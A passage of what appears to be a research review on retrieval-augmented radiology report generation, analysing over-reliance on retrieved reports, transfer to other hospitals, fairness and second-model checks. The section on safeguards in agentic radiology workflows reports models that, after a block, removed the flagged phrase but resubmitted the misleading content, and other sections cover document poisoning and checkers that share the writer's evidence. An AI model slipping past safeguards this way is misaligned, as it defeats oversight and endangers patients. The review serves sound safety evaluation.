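After training, MMed-RAG's copy-reference rate on the eye photographs fell from 55.08% to 28.19%, and its over-reliance rate fell from 43.31% to 8.38%. Given the appendix's definition of over-reliance and the full system's accuracy of 87.9%, retrieval then caused errors in only about 1% of all answers. On MIMIC-CXR questions, RULE answered 83.9% correctly and MMed-RAG 83.6%, compared with 75.8% for the original model.

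### Results for written reports

The evidence for report writing is much weaker. RULE and MMed-RAG scored reports only by word overlap, on a scale of 0 to 100. The ROUGE-L score in the table is higher when more words appear in the same order as in the reference report. The second row shows results for the original model when it always picks the most probable next word.

| System | IU X-ray, BLEU | IU X-ray, ROUGE-L | MIMIC-CXR, BLEU | MIMIC-CXR, ROUGE-L |
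|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-Med, most probable word | 11.5 | 15.4 | 16.6 | 14.3 |
| FactMM-RAG | 14.7 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 15.8 |
| RULE | 27.5 | 23.2 | 18.6 | 16.0 |
| MMed-RAG | 31.4 | 25.6 | 23.3 | 12.3 |

On IU X-ray, RULE and MMed-RAG both scored far higher than the other systems. On MIMIC-CXR, RULE did no better than FactMM-RAG, which has no training against over-reliance on retrieved text. The original model could also get two-thirds of RULE's BLEU gain on MIMIC-CXR without further training, by choosing the most probable word at each step. MMed-RAG had the highest BLEU on MIMIC-CXR but a lower ROUGE-L than the original model.

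Small differences in this table deserve little weight. Each BLEU figure is supposed to be the average of four versions of the score, but the table lists 31.4 for MMed-RAG on IU X-ray, where the four individual scores average 28.5.

The abstract of *MMed-RAG* describes its gains as improvements in factual accuracy, but the 69.1% improvement the paper reports for report writing is a relative gain in word overlap. As the example at the start showed, a draft that wrongly states that the woman has no effusion would score very well on word-overlap measures. Neither paper counts unsupported findings in the reports, so we don't know whether this training makes reports safer.

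*Making medical vision-language models think causally across modalities with retrieval-augmented cross-modal reasoning* (2026) describes a later system that raised BLEU on MIMIC-CXR to 25.8, but takes the older systems' scores from the MMed-RAG paper instead of rerunning those systems. The result extends the earlier ones but does not answer the question.

The way the pairs are made also suits questions better than reports. The selection rule needs an answer that is right or wrong, and a report is usually partly both. MMed-RAG had only 701 pairs for radiology reports, compared with 4,836 for radiology questions. Reports are much closer to descriptions than to yes-or-no answers, and in RULE, pairs built from image descriptions helped less than pairs built from questions. On the eye photographs, accuracy on questions was 67.5% with description pairs, 84.8% with question pairs, and 68.0% with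 a mix of the two. Xia and colleagues conclude that the description pairs push the model away from the retrieved text without teaching it when to use that text.

### Is it really training against over-reliance?

The ablations raise a doubt about what the model learns. Xia and colleagues trained MMed-RAG with each kind of pair separately and together. The IU X-ray results follow, and each score is an average of three measures.

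| Pairs in training | Questions | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 10.0 |
| Use the image | 80.2 | 19.4 |
| Use helpful text | 80.3 | 20.2 |
| Resist misleading text | 81.3 | 19.4 |
| Image and helpful text | 82.6 | 22.7 |
| Image and misleading text | 83.0 | 24.5 |
| Helpful and misleading text | 83.6 | 25.8 |
| All three | 85.6 | 29.7 |

Pairs that teach the model to follow retrieved text and pairs that teach it to resist retrieved text gave nearly the same improvement. Much of the gain most likely comes from something they share. All the pairs contain correct answers about images from the same collection as the test, so the model may just be learning the material. Combinations of pair types also contain more pairs, which could explain why they did better than single types. Xia and colleagues write that combining image pairs with misleading-text pairs was the most effective of the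 three two-way combinations, but in their table the combination of helpful-text and misleading-text pairs scored higher on both tasks.

The gains were smaller on images from other sources, where such learning would help less. Accuracy on pathology questions rose from 59.7% to 62.9%. For eye reports, BLEU rose from 17.1 to 22.6, but ROUGE-L fell from 20.1 to 15.0.

Settling this would require comparing preference training with ordinary fine-tuning on the same correct answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison, without retrieval, in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*. They trained two medical models with ordinary fine-tuning and with nine variants of DPO. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on questions rose from 38.7% to 41.0% with fine-tuning and to between 39.0% and 42.0% with DPO, so preference training had little advantage.

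Most of the training made LLaVA-Med's MIMIC-CXR reports worse. A language model measured completeness, the share of statements in the reference report that each draft supported. LLaVA-Med's completeness fell from 15.8% to 11.0% after fine-tuning, and to between 10.8% and 13.1% with seven of the nine DPO variants. Eight of the nine also contradicted the reference slightly more often. The other model, HuatuoGPT-Vision, changed by less than one percentage point in completeness. The training used general medical instructions, not X-ray reports, which may explain part of the loss. Still, better answers to questions don't guarantee better reports.

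Kim and colleagues also found that 97.5% of the reports they examined from the original LLaVA-Med misread the image in some way. This limits how much training against over-reliance on retrieved text can help. A model that disregards a false retrieved report has to rely on its own reading of the image, and if that reading is usually wrong, its report will contain its own errors instead of the retriever's.

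Training a model to avoid one kind of wording can also make its predictions worse. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) describes a model that assessed patients for cognitive decline and kept referring to MRI findings that it had no evidence for. Preference training was meant to stop this. In a different group of patients, F1 rose from 0.153 to 0.459 in one input condition but fell in two others, from 0.728 to 0.496 and from 0.723 to 0.477, not far above the 0.40 expected from guessing. The training pairs marked answers as bad for mentioning MRI, whether or not the answers were correct.

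One response is to make the pairs more precise. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, edit the model's own text so that the preferred and rejected versions differ only in the clinically important words. For the woman's report, one version might describe a small left effusion and the other no effusion, with every other sentence identical. Each pair also comes with an image with the lesion obscured. The method did better than standard DPO at both answering questions and writing reports, for one medical and one general model. It addresses the problem that a report is rarely all right or all wrong. However, the rejected text comes from edits rather than a retriever's mistakes, so the effect on over-reliance is untested.

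### Newer models when text and image disagree

More capable models still have this problem, as the text-swapping test with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed. When Restrepo and colleagues gave these two models only the text, both scored 83%, the same as with the X-ray, so the image had added nothing to their scores. The labels in this test came from the radiologists' reports, which favours a model that reads text well, but that can't explain why the models kept following text that contradicted the X-ray. Instructing the models to prioritise the image made no meaningful difference.

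Restrepo and colleagues define the flip rate as the share of originally correct answers that become wrong, and report 66.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61.9% for GPT-5. These rates are too low for that denominator if accuracy fell from 83% to 17% and 18%, respectively, because at least 80% and 78% of the correct answers must then have become wrong. The published rates therefore either understate the effect or come from a somewhat different set of runs.

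Restrepo and colleagues added misleading history to the prompt in the form of unrelated reports, each with the opposite result from the current X-ray. One of the five reports was for an earlier chest X-ray. The misleading history made at most 2.8% of GPT-5's correct answers and 1.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong, compared with up to 18.8% of MedGemma 1.5's.

The models evidently distinguished old reports from current ones, but they also had the correct text for the current X-ray and could have found the answer there without checking the history against the image. A generator that drafts a report has no such text, because the report doesn't exist yet. In the test with a radiologist's rewritten cases, the models had no correct text either, and misleading earlier reports overturned most of their correct answers.

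Researchers can also change the image and leave the text alone. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced images with similar ones for which the correct answer was different. Across four models, this lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical questions, but by 48 to 61 points on questions about everyday pictures and charts. If changing the image barely affects a model's answers, the model can't use the image to reject a false report.

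They then used reinforcement learning to train a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL, to attend more to the image. The resulting model, CORAL, earns 1 point in training for a correct answer and another 0.5 if its answer changes when the image is replaced with a similar one with a different correct answer. The table shows accuracy on 400 questions from four medical collections.

| Image | Before training | After training |
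|---|---|---|
| Real | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Cut into patches and shuffled | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| Blank | 43.5% | 51.0% |
| None | 34.5% | 50.8% |

Accuracy with the real image rose by about seven points. The share of questions the model got wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. Zafar and colleagues regard this as the main safety benefit.

Other results point the opposite way. Accuracy with no image rose by 16 points, more than twice the gain with the real image, so the model got better at guessing from the question. It also gave the same answer for the real and the shuffled image in 69.8% of cases after training, up from 51.8%. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this and call the method incomplete. The training and test questions also came from overlapping collections.

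The choice of replacement images may be part of the reason. An image qualified if its answer in the collection differed from the original's, but that answer seems to belong to the replacement's own question. Some replacements had a similarity of 1.00 to the original, so they may have been the same picture paired with another question. If so, the correct answer stays the same, and the extra half point rewards the model for changing it.

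## Tests with incomplete guidance and in other hospitals

Most of the experiments so far took their test patients and knowledge base from the same collection. A hospital that adopts a report-writing system may get its knowledge base from a place with different scanners, patients and reporting habits, or have only a few hundred reports of its own. The most detailed evidence on this comes from RG-MVR, a chest X-ray system whose knowledge base contains only MIMIC-CXR reports. Its developers also tested it on IU X-ray and at a hospital in Dalian, China.

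### How RG-MVR weighs retrieved text

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, set out to limit the damage from retrieved reports that resemble an X-ray but contradict it. RG-MVR uses the retrieved reports, stored as embeddings, in two ways. A small network condenses all of them into one summary. Separately, the system averages the few embeddings closest to the image, giving the closest ones the most weight, and passes the result through a gate:

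evidence = *g* × top-ranked text features + (1 − *g*) × image features

This works like GraphRAG-Rad's mixing step, except that *g* has a separate value for each feature. The summary bypasses this gate, so a false finding that many of the retrieved reports share could still reach the generated report.

Another component weighs the image, the summary and the gated evidence for each patient. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether these weights reflect how accurate the retrieved text is. Finally, a diagnostic component predicts whether the report should mention each disease and, if so, whether to describe it as present, absent or uncertain. The generator receives these predictions as tags.

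In the table, the hallucination rate is the share of positive labels in the drafts that the reference reports don't support.

| Version | Recall | CheXbert F1 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.490 | 0.460 | 41.5% |
| Plus retrieval component | 0.547 | 0.477 | 46.0% |
| Plus weighing component | 0.550 | 0.482 | 44.7% |
| Plus diagnostic component | 0.532 | 0.467 | 43.9% |
| All three | 0.518 | 0.483 | 39.1% |

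Adding the retrieval component increased both true and false findings, even though the component includes the gate. Each of the other two components had the same effect on its own, so the extra false findings may come from a general tendency to report more rather than from copying retrieved text. Fan and colleagues didn't check how many of the false findings appeared in that text. The base model may also use retrieval already, since RG-MVR builds on PromptMRG, an earlier system with a similar store of reports.

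During training, RG-MVR learns how much weight to give to writing and to diagnosis, and the full system's low hallucination rate depends heavily on this. With fixed weights, its hallucination rate was 48.1%, higher than the base model's.

### RG-MVR in two other places

On IU X-ray, RG-MVR's CheXbert F1 fell from 0.483 to 0.202, but its BLEU-4 barely changed, from 0.118 to 0.110. The drafts still read like radiologists' reports, so a hospital that checked only the wording would not notice the drop in clinical accuracy.

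At the Dalian hospital, F1 was 0.071 on 22 examinations. The published error rates imply that the reference reports for these examinations had 23 positive labels in total.

| Version | Correct positive labels | False positive labels | Patients with a false label | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 49 | 20 | 0.099 |
| RG-MVR | 3 | 21 | 9 | 0.071 |
| RG-MVR without retrieval | 2 | 21 | 15 | 0.049 |
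| RG-MVR with correct diagnostic tags | 14 | 5 | 5 | 0.462 |

The F1 scores appear to be averages over patients. Pooling the labels gives 0.13 for RG-MVR and 0.11 for the base model, which reverses their order, but three and four correct labels are too few to rank the models reliably. RG-MVR reported far fewer false findings than the base model, but it made as many false positive labels with retrieval switched off as with it on.

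Two physicians assessed the drafts from the base model and RG-MVR for the same 22 examinations.

| Drafts with at least one | Base model | RG-MVR | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unsupported statement | 22 | 20 | 0.500 |
| Unsupported comparison with an earlier exam | 20 | 9 | 0.001 |
| Unsupported statement about a device or procedure | 15 | 7 | 0.021 |

RG-MVR made fewer errors of two kinds, but nearly every draft still contained an error. The physicians didn't assess the version without retrieval, so the improvement may have come from a component other than retrieval. The device result would also not be significant at the 0.05 level after correcting for testing three outcomes.

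The assessment has more serious weaknesses than its size. Fan and colleagues couldn't verify the blinding or confirm exactly which files the physicians saw, and they worked out which model had written each draft by matching the text afterwards. The two physicians' notes on what the base model had missed were identical for 21 of the 22 examinations, apart from trivial formatting differences. Independent reviewers would hardly ever write the same notes, so the assessment is probably closer to one review than two.

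### Why the knowledge base isn't the only suspect

F1 probably dropped mainly because RG-MVR misread the new images, not because of the Boston reports in its knowledge base. Switching off retrieval in Dalian didn't help, and supplying correct diagnostic tags raised F1 to 0.462 with the same knowledge base. However, those tags came from the reference reports, which probably inflates CheXbert F1, as in LaB-RAG's oracle test. RadGraph F1 did not improve (0.082 without the correct tags and 0.080 with them).

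Systems that don't retrieve reports also do worse on IU X-ray. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, R2Gen's score fell by about half, from 0.276 on MIMIC-CXR to 0.145 on IU X-ray, while RG-MVR's fell by 58%.

Part of such a drop can occur because a smaller share of the labels is positive, even if the generator reads the images just as well. Suppose a generator detects half of the findings that are present and wrongly reports 8% of those that are absent. Its F1 is 0.51 if 15% of the labels in a collection are positive, but 0.29 if only 4% are, as might happen among outpatients.

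A better test would keep the patients the same and change the knowledge base. *DiffVP* (2026) comes close, although its knowledge base holds normal chest CT scans instead of text. The system pairs each new scan with a random normal one and gives the generator the differences between them. F1 was 0.421 with normal scans from the same collection and 0.128 with normal scans from a different one. Scans from the other collection gave a lower F1 than no comparison scan at all, which gave 0.256 with predicted diagnoses and 0.159 without them.

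The size of this effect is doubtful. F1 fell to 0.130 when only 10% of the normal scans came from the other collection. If one patient in ten had a comparison scan from that collection, we would expect about 0.39, so something else probably changed between the runs. Also, all seven scores for a pool with 50% of scans from the other collection are identical to those for a pool with 50% abnormal scans, which looks like a copying mistake.

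*From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) changed the example reports in the prompt. Two language models used radiologists' written findings to write conclusions for 1,009 liver MRI examinations from a second hospital. The score combines similarity of wording, correct diagnostic terms and the order of the diagnoses.

| Instructions | Examples | Scoring | Kimi-K2 | DeepSeek-V3 |
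|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital's | None | Original | 0.615 | 0.651 |
| First hospital's | 25 from first hospital | Original | 0.673 | 0.691 |
| Adapted | 25 from first hospital | Original | 0.723 | 0.715 |
| Adapted | None | Revised | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Adapted | 25 from second hospital | Revised | 0.774 | 0.768 |

The last two rows use the same scoring, so they can be compared directly, and local examples were clearly better than none. Wang and colleagues also conclude that local examples are better than the first hospital's, but the revised scoring accepts synonyms, which could explain that difference. The wording score, which accepting synonyms shouldn't affect, was practically the same with either hospital's examples (0.789 and 0.788 for Kimi-K2). Adapting the instructions to local terminology may matter more than where the examples come from.

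### Retrieval in a new hospital

The retriever can also fail on unfamiliar images or reports. In *Improving Factuality of 3D Brain MRI Report Generation with Paired Image-domain Retrieval* (2024), retrieval precision was 94.0% on scans from the developers' own cohort but only about 71% on an external one. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) tested whether a model trained to match images with reports on PadChest, a Spanish chest X-ray collection, could find the correct report for images in IU X-ray. The results were low and often close to chance, but the test counted every other patient's report as wrong, even if it fitted the image.

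Changing the collection can also make retrieval look better. *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Model Encoders for Image-Text Retrieval* (2025) measured retrieval with GREEN, a score based on a language model's count of errors, and reported 0.308 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.618 on IU X-ray. The IU X-ray score is probably higher because many of its reports are normal, and almost any normal report fits them. The same paper found that adding a hospital's own reports to the training data made retrieval worse, because those reports were full of abbreviations and often contained only an impression. The paper's new text encoder reduced this loss.

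The scores of CliQ-RRG, which uses a graph of published medical facts, fell much less than those of RG-MVR. Raghaw and colleagues tested CliQ-RRG on X-rays from 79 sites without further training. CheXbert F1 fell from 0.610 on MIMIC-CXR to 0.581, and RadGraph F1 fell from 0.325 to 0.289. General facts may transfer better than one hospital's reports, but the comparison doesn't show this, because CliQ-RRG writes questions and answers and was tested on a different collection.

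### Small collections and rare findings

Idoko and colleagues warn that retrieval could be especially risky in African hospitals and other places with few radiologists, where a system might have only a few hundred local reports to search and so be less likely to find a suitable match. Their pool of 400 studies often supplied abnormal reports for normal X-rays, but they didn't try other pool sizes, so their data don't show how quickly the risk grows as the pool shrinks.

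If a rare finding appears in one report in 500, a collection of 300 reports has only a 45% chance of containing an example. A collection of 3,000 would almost certainly contain one, but it would contain only about six on average, which is too few for AR-RRG's vote because it needs seven matching cases.

Average scores can hide such gaps. *ASTAR* (2026) describes software that builds a reporting template from old reports, in this case for fetal brain MRI. A template built from 32 reports covered almost nothing in 39.7% of test reports. Using 2,048 source reports lowered that share to 14.5%, and adding more didn't reduce it further. Yet the average word overlap between reconstructed and original reports stayed between 0.68 and 0.70, because the extra source reports mainly helped with unusual cases.

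Templates built from one collection may also leave out much of what another contains. *TEMPLAR* (2026) compared its template builder with ASTAR's. In one transfer between collections, TEMPLAR's templates covered 85% of the content and ASTAR's covered 55%. In another, both covered only 44%, so a better method doesn't necessarily make up for missing source material. Both studies used existing reports, so they measure what a knowledge base lacks but not what a generator would write when that content is missing.

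A larger knowledge base can lower a system's scores. *MAC-RRG* (2026), which generates X-ray reports, generally scored best with about 400 passages in its knowledge base and did worse on every score with 1,500. The developers suspect that the larger set contained more redundant or irrelevant text. They used only word-overlap scores, so the effect on false findings is unknown.

Some evidence also suggests that retrieval helps with rare diseases if the collection includes them. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026) found that retrieval-based systems were noticeably more accurate on rare cases but less reliable on common ones.

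No study seems to have tested incomplete guidance directly by removing every report of a particular finding from the knowledge base and then drafting reports for patients who have it. An accidental example arose when *PACER* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an older system, EKAGen, for comparison, and eleven test patients had no entry in EKAGen's knowledge base. *PACER* scored the system once with empty reports for these patients and once with a nearest-neighbour substitute. A substitute may describe someone else's disease, whereas an empty report at least alerts the physician. Eleven patients are too few for either method to change the average score much.

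### Outdated entries

Recommendations, disease classifications and device names go out of date, but a description of a pleural effusion doesn't. Old report collections also lack new diseases. The MIMIC-CXR reports date from 2011 to 2016, so none of them can describe COVID-19.

No study appears to have tested how outdated knowledge-base entries affect drafted reports, so the evidence comes from models that answer text questions. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated documents can make a model wrongly answer questions that it gets right without retrieval, even when the prompt doesn't tell it to follow the documents. Using the documents' dates during retrieval reduced the problem when the dates were reliable.

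Access to current sources doesn't always help. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5 with each of two search tools on questions about current medical guidelines. Accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one but fell to 76.6% with the other. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested five models on questions where medical knowledge had changed. Adding the top PubMed search result raised their F1 scores by 3 to 16 points, but none scored above 43.

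### Missing views and previous reports

Guidance can also be incomplete when part of the patient's own record is missing. PACER always receives a frontal chest X-ray and, if available, the reason for the exam. Chen and colleagues tested it with and without a lateral (side) view and the patient's previous report. The table compares its CheXbert F1 with that of LLM-RG4, an earlier system.

| Inputs | Test records | PACER | LLM-RG4 |
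|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal view | 2,357 | 0.632 | 0.609 |
| Frontal view and previous report | 2,026 | 0.638 | 0.610 |
| Frontal and lateral views | 1,004 | 0.583 | 0.559 |
| Both views and previous report | 828 | 0.586 | 0.563 |

Each row has its own test set, so the differences between rows don't measure the effect of a missing input. PACER's F1 is 0.003 to 0.006 lower without the previous report and about 0.05 higher without the lateral view. Patients well enough to stand for a lateral view probably have fewer findings, which would lower F1 for the reason given earlier. LLM-RG4 shows the same pattern, which also suggests that the differences come from the test sets. A fair test would compare reports drafted for the same patients with and without each input.

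To handle missing inputs, PACER averages the features of only the available sources, so that a missing one doesn't dilute the rest. It combines this average with a code that marks which sources are present and uses both to adjust the generator's input. The adjustment raised F1, averaged over the four settings, from 0.600 to 0.610. A version without the averaged features and the code reached 0.606, so together they added only 0.004.

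CheXbert doesn't score comparisons with earlier exams, where a previous report should matter most. In one example, a patient had a new PICC line, and the previous report mentioned only pacemaker leads. Given that report, LLM-RG4 wrote that the line had been "pulled back", whereas PACER correctly described it as new. Even a correct previous report about the right patient can therefore lead to a false comparison.

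### Differences between patient groups

A knowledge base with few patients from a particular group may offer that group poorer matches. In the RG-MVR study, 3.6% of the MIMIC-CXR patients whose ethnicity was known were Asian, and the system's last test was in China. Fan and colleagues didn't examine whether this affected the results. No published study appears to measure whether errors in retrieved reports reach drafts for some patient groups more often than for others.

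Two studies measured group differences in generated reports, but neither tested the effect of retrieval. *FairLLaVA* (2026) found gaps by race, age and gender on MIMIC-CXR and reduced them with a different fine-tuning method. It also shows that a model can have a small gap and still write poor reports for every group. One general model had the smallest racial gap in GREEN scores, but its overall score was 16.1 out of 100, compared with 34.3 for FairLLaVA.

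*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found no statistically significant differences by sex, age or race and concluded that its system was equitable. That conclusion is too strong, because the average score was 1.13 for white women and 0.92 for non-white women (higher is better). The gap of nearly a fifth could be due to chance, but it is not evidence of equal performance.

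The closest evidence on retrieval comes from classification. In *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL on detecting glaucoma in eye images, with eight example cases in the prompt. Each gap in the table is the percentage-point difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy.

| Examples | Accuracy | Gender gap | Race gap | Ethnicity gap |
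|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 5.1 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| Random | 65.0% | 4.1 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Most similar | 65.3% | 3.2 | 4.2 | 15.0 |
| Balanced by group | 66.4% | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |

Choosing the most similar cases, as a retriever does, narrowed two of the gaps but produced the largest ethnicity gap. Li and colleagues attribute unfairness to examples that over-represent some groups, and report a correlation of 0.67 between imbalance and accuracy gaps, apparently from only nine points. But the random examples were slightly more unbalanced by ethnicity than the similar ones (86% against 82%) and had a much smaller ethnicity gap, so imbalance can't fully explain the gaps, though it may contribute.

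*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that a classifier could predict patients' sex (AUC 0.93), age group (0.82) and race (0.77) from chest X-ray embeddings. A retriever that uses such embeddings may therefore favour patients from the same group as the person being examined, which could help if that group is well represented and hurt if it is not.

Which group gets worse results depends on the model and the task. *MedImageInsight* (2024) classified X-rays by their nearest neighbours, which is close to what a retriever does. Its average AUC with BioMedCLIP, the retriever in Idoko and colleagues' experiment, was 82.3% for women and 78.5% for men. By contrast, Rafferty and Rajan tested an ordinary classifier that did better for men in all three collections, and best for patients aged 40 to 64.

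The evidence on language is indirect and limited to text. According to *MMed-Bench-IR* (2026), developers build and test medical retrieval systems mostly in English. The benchmark measures how well systems retrieve English passages for queries in other languages, but it has no images. A hospital that writes reports in another language would have to test for itself whether a retriever trained on English reports can match its X-rays to those reports.

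## Second models and physicians as checks

Suppose the generator copies a finding of an enlarged heart from another patient's report into the draft for the woman with the small left effusion, whose heart is not enlarged. Some systems have a second model check the draft, and in ordinary use a physician reads it before signing. Either check can catch the mistake before it enters her record.

### Models that revise a draft

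*MARCH* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) imitates the hierarchy of a radiology department. A "resident" model drafts a report from a chest CT scan. Several "fellows", all running on GPT-4.1, each revise the draft. Each fellow uses three old reports found by its own kind of search, such as one for similar scans or one for similar predicted conditions. An "attending", GPT-4o, merges the revisions and sends the result back to the fellows, who agree with it, correct it or add to it. This continues until they reach a consensus or a maximum number of rounds.

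The draft alone had a clinical F1 of 0.219 over 18 conditions. Adding one fellow, a language model given retrieved reports, for one round raised it to 0.332. Several fellows raised it to 0.352, several rounds to 0.362 and the complete system to 0.399. The first fellow accounts for 0.113 of the total gain of 0.180, so most of the benefit came from this step rather than from the discussion. Lin and colleagues, however, write that removing the consensus stage caused the most notable drop.

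The comparison gives no separate counts of the false findings the fellows removed, the false findings they added and the correct findings they deleted. Many errors remained in the final reports, which had a precision of 0.495 and a recall of 0.335. About half of the conditions they reported had no match in the radiologist's report, and they missed about two-thirds of the conditions the radiologist described.

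Only the resident processes the scan. The fellows and the attending work from text, so they cannot check the scan for an enlarged heart. This may be why the choice of language model hardly mattered. F1 stayed between 0.391 and 0.399 with four models, and GPT-5 had the lowest score.

### Why a shared knowledge base weakens the check

All of MARCH's fellows search the same training collection. In the invented case, a checker that searches the collection used to write the draft may well retrieve the same old report, find "enlarged heart" in it and accept the draft as correct. A second checker would probably do the same.

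Suppose each checker misses 30% of false findings. If the misses are independent, two checkers both miss only 9%. Suppose instead that 20% of false findings also appear in the shared retrieved text, where every checker accepts them, and that each checker independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each checker still misses 30% overall, but two checkers now both miss about 21%, so adding the second helps much less.

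| Checkers | All miss it, independent | All miss it, shared text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) report some evidence of this effect in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*. They gave 34 language models 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. Each model answered once without help and once with a summary of evidence from a curated radiology knowledge base. All the models received the same summary for a given question.

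The researchers measured robustness (the share of models that answered a question correctly) and entropy, which is 0 when all the models give the same answer and rises as their answers spread out. Mean robustness rose from 0.74 to 0.81, and median entropy fell from 0.48 to 0.13. Entropy is 0.13 when 33 of the 34 models agree.

| Result over 169 questions | Without evidence | With shared evidence |
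|---|---|---|
| Most common answer was correct | 153 | 149 |
| Most common answer was wrong | 16 | 20 |
| At least 80% agreed, but under 40% were correct | 1 | 3 |

The average model improved, but a vote among all 34 would have been slightly less accurate, at 88.2% instead of 90.5%. On 11 questions, the shared evidence increased agreement on a wrong answer. In the worst cases, robustness fell by 0.79, equivalent to 27 fewer models answering correctly.

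A change of four questions could easily be chance, and some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, such as a mean entropy with evidence of 0.40 for all questions together but 0.20 and 0.38 for the two sets that make them up. The knowledge base was also much better than a collection of reports about other patients, and agreement usually grew around correct answers (95 questions). Still, the study is good evidence that agreement among models means less when they have all read the same text. Longer answers were no more reliable. With the shared evidence, the median length was 660 tokens (word fragments) for correct answers and 668 for wrong ones.

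### Checking the text for errors

Other checkers look for mistakes in a finished report. The method in *Integrating Knowledge Retrieval and Large Language Models for Clinical Report Correction* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) first decides whether the report contains an error, then locates it, then rewrites the text. The language model receives the report, a list of its clinical terms and relations from RadGraph, and similar information from the closest matches among 112,251 MIMIC-CXR reports.

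Of the 1,622 reports in the test set, 512 were unchanged and 1,110 each had one inserted error, either a finding swapped for an irrelevant one or a deleted negation such as "no evidence of". Combining the two sources of information improved detection, location and correction. Working in three steps also improved the wording of the corrections by 4.5% to 26.8% for most models, though one small model got slightly worse.

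The scoring makes these results hard to apply. Detection is scored by accuracy, which counts missed errors and false alarms equally, and a checker that flagged every report would be 68% accurate. The correction score covers only reports where the model correctly detected an error, and even a poor correction can score well because most of the text needs no change.

The later paper *Error Correction in Radiology Reports* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined a medical knowledge graph with retrieval and tested more realistic errors, including speech-recognition mistakes. Detection accuracy rose by 31.56% in the best case among several language models.

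These systems don't receive the image. If the woman's draft wrongly reports an enlarged heart in both the findings and the impression, the text is still consistent. Retrieval might make this worse, because a search for similar reports will tend to return those of patients who do have an enlarged heart. Text checks are better suited to slips such as an effusion that changes sides between sections. *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) checked 638 reports for such errors, including text in the wrong section and anatomy that didn't fit the patient's sex.

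Test sets also make false alarms look rarer than they would be in a hospital. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* used 100 reports with errors and only 20 without. Suppose a checker catches 80% of faulty reports and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. On Wu and colleagues' 2024 test set, 95% of its flags would be correct. If only 2% of reports were faulty, 14% of its flags would be correct. The share was similar in the audit of MIMIC-III reports, where physicians confirmed errors in 14 of the 88 that the software flagged. AI drafts contain far more errors than signed reports, so a smaller share of the flags on them should be false.

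The clearest figures on detection and false alarms come from a simulation without images. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six language models read invented patient records and write texts such as summaries for a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment. In 43 of the 91 case versions, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as an outside letter that put a pneumothorax on the wrong side.

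| Safeguard | Runs with a serious error | Blocks | Justified blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond basic permissions | 19.4% | – | – |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| Rules and a second model | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

Together, the safeguards prevented about a third of the serious errors, but about two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. In 24% of the runs with at least one justified block, a serious error still got through, sometimes because the first model removed the blocked phrase but resubmitted the misleading content.

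The models had usually opened the misleading document, and 58% of their false written statements in these cases cited it. The checker received the same documents. Using a much larger model as the checker for two of the six writers didn't reduce errors further. Eminovic and colleagues take this to mean that the remaining errors looked well supported, as we'd expect when the writer and the checker rely on the same evidence.

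### Real citations for the wrong patient

Even when a generator cites a source for each statement and software checks the citations, errors can get through. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes a failure in which a physician asks about one drug and the model presents genuine evidence about another as if it applied to the first. Every claim comes from a real document, so checks for invented facts and false citations miss the error.

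Under the most adversarial conditions, the rate of this misattribution ranged from 8% to 87% across 13 models, and medical training didn't protect against it. In a system already in use, the rate was 7.8% over 740 pairs of drugs and diseases, and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. A check that the evidence concerned the right drug found 98.7% of the errors, and 97.0% of its flags were correct. When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, misattribution disappeared, but the models made up claims instead.

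In report generation, the wrong entity is usually another patient. A citation for the woman's enlarged heart could lead to a radiologist's genuine report of an enlarged heart in someone else, and an ordinary citation check would pass it. Checking that the cited report describes the same patient would catch the error, but it would also reject every correct finding taken from the knowledge base, because all of those reports describe other people. Checking whether a finding is true of this patient requires the image, because a citation shows only where the sentence came from.

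The stricter check is more useful for the patient's own records. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical reasoning over these records, accepts a claim only if the cited evidence comes from the right patient and hospital encounter and fits the timing.

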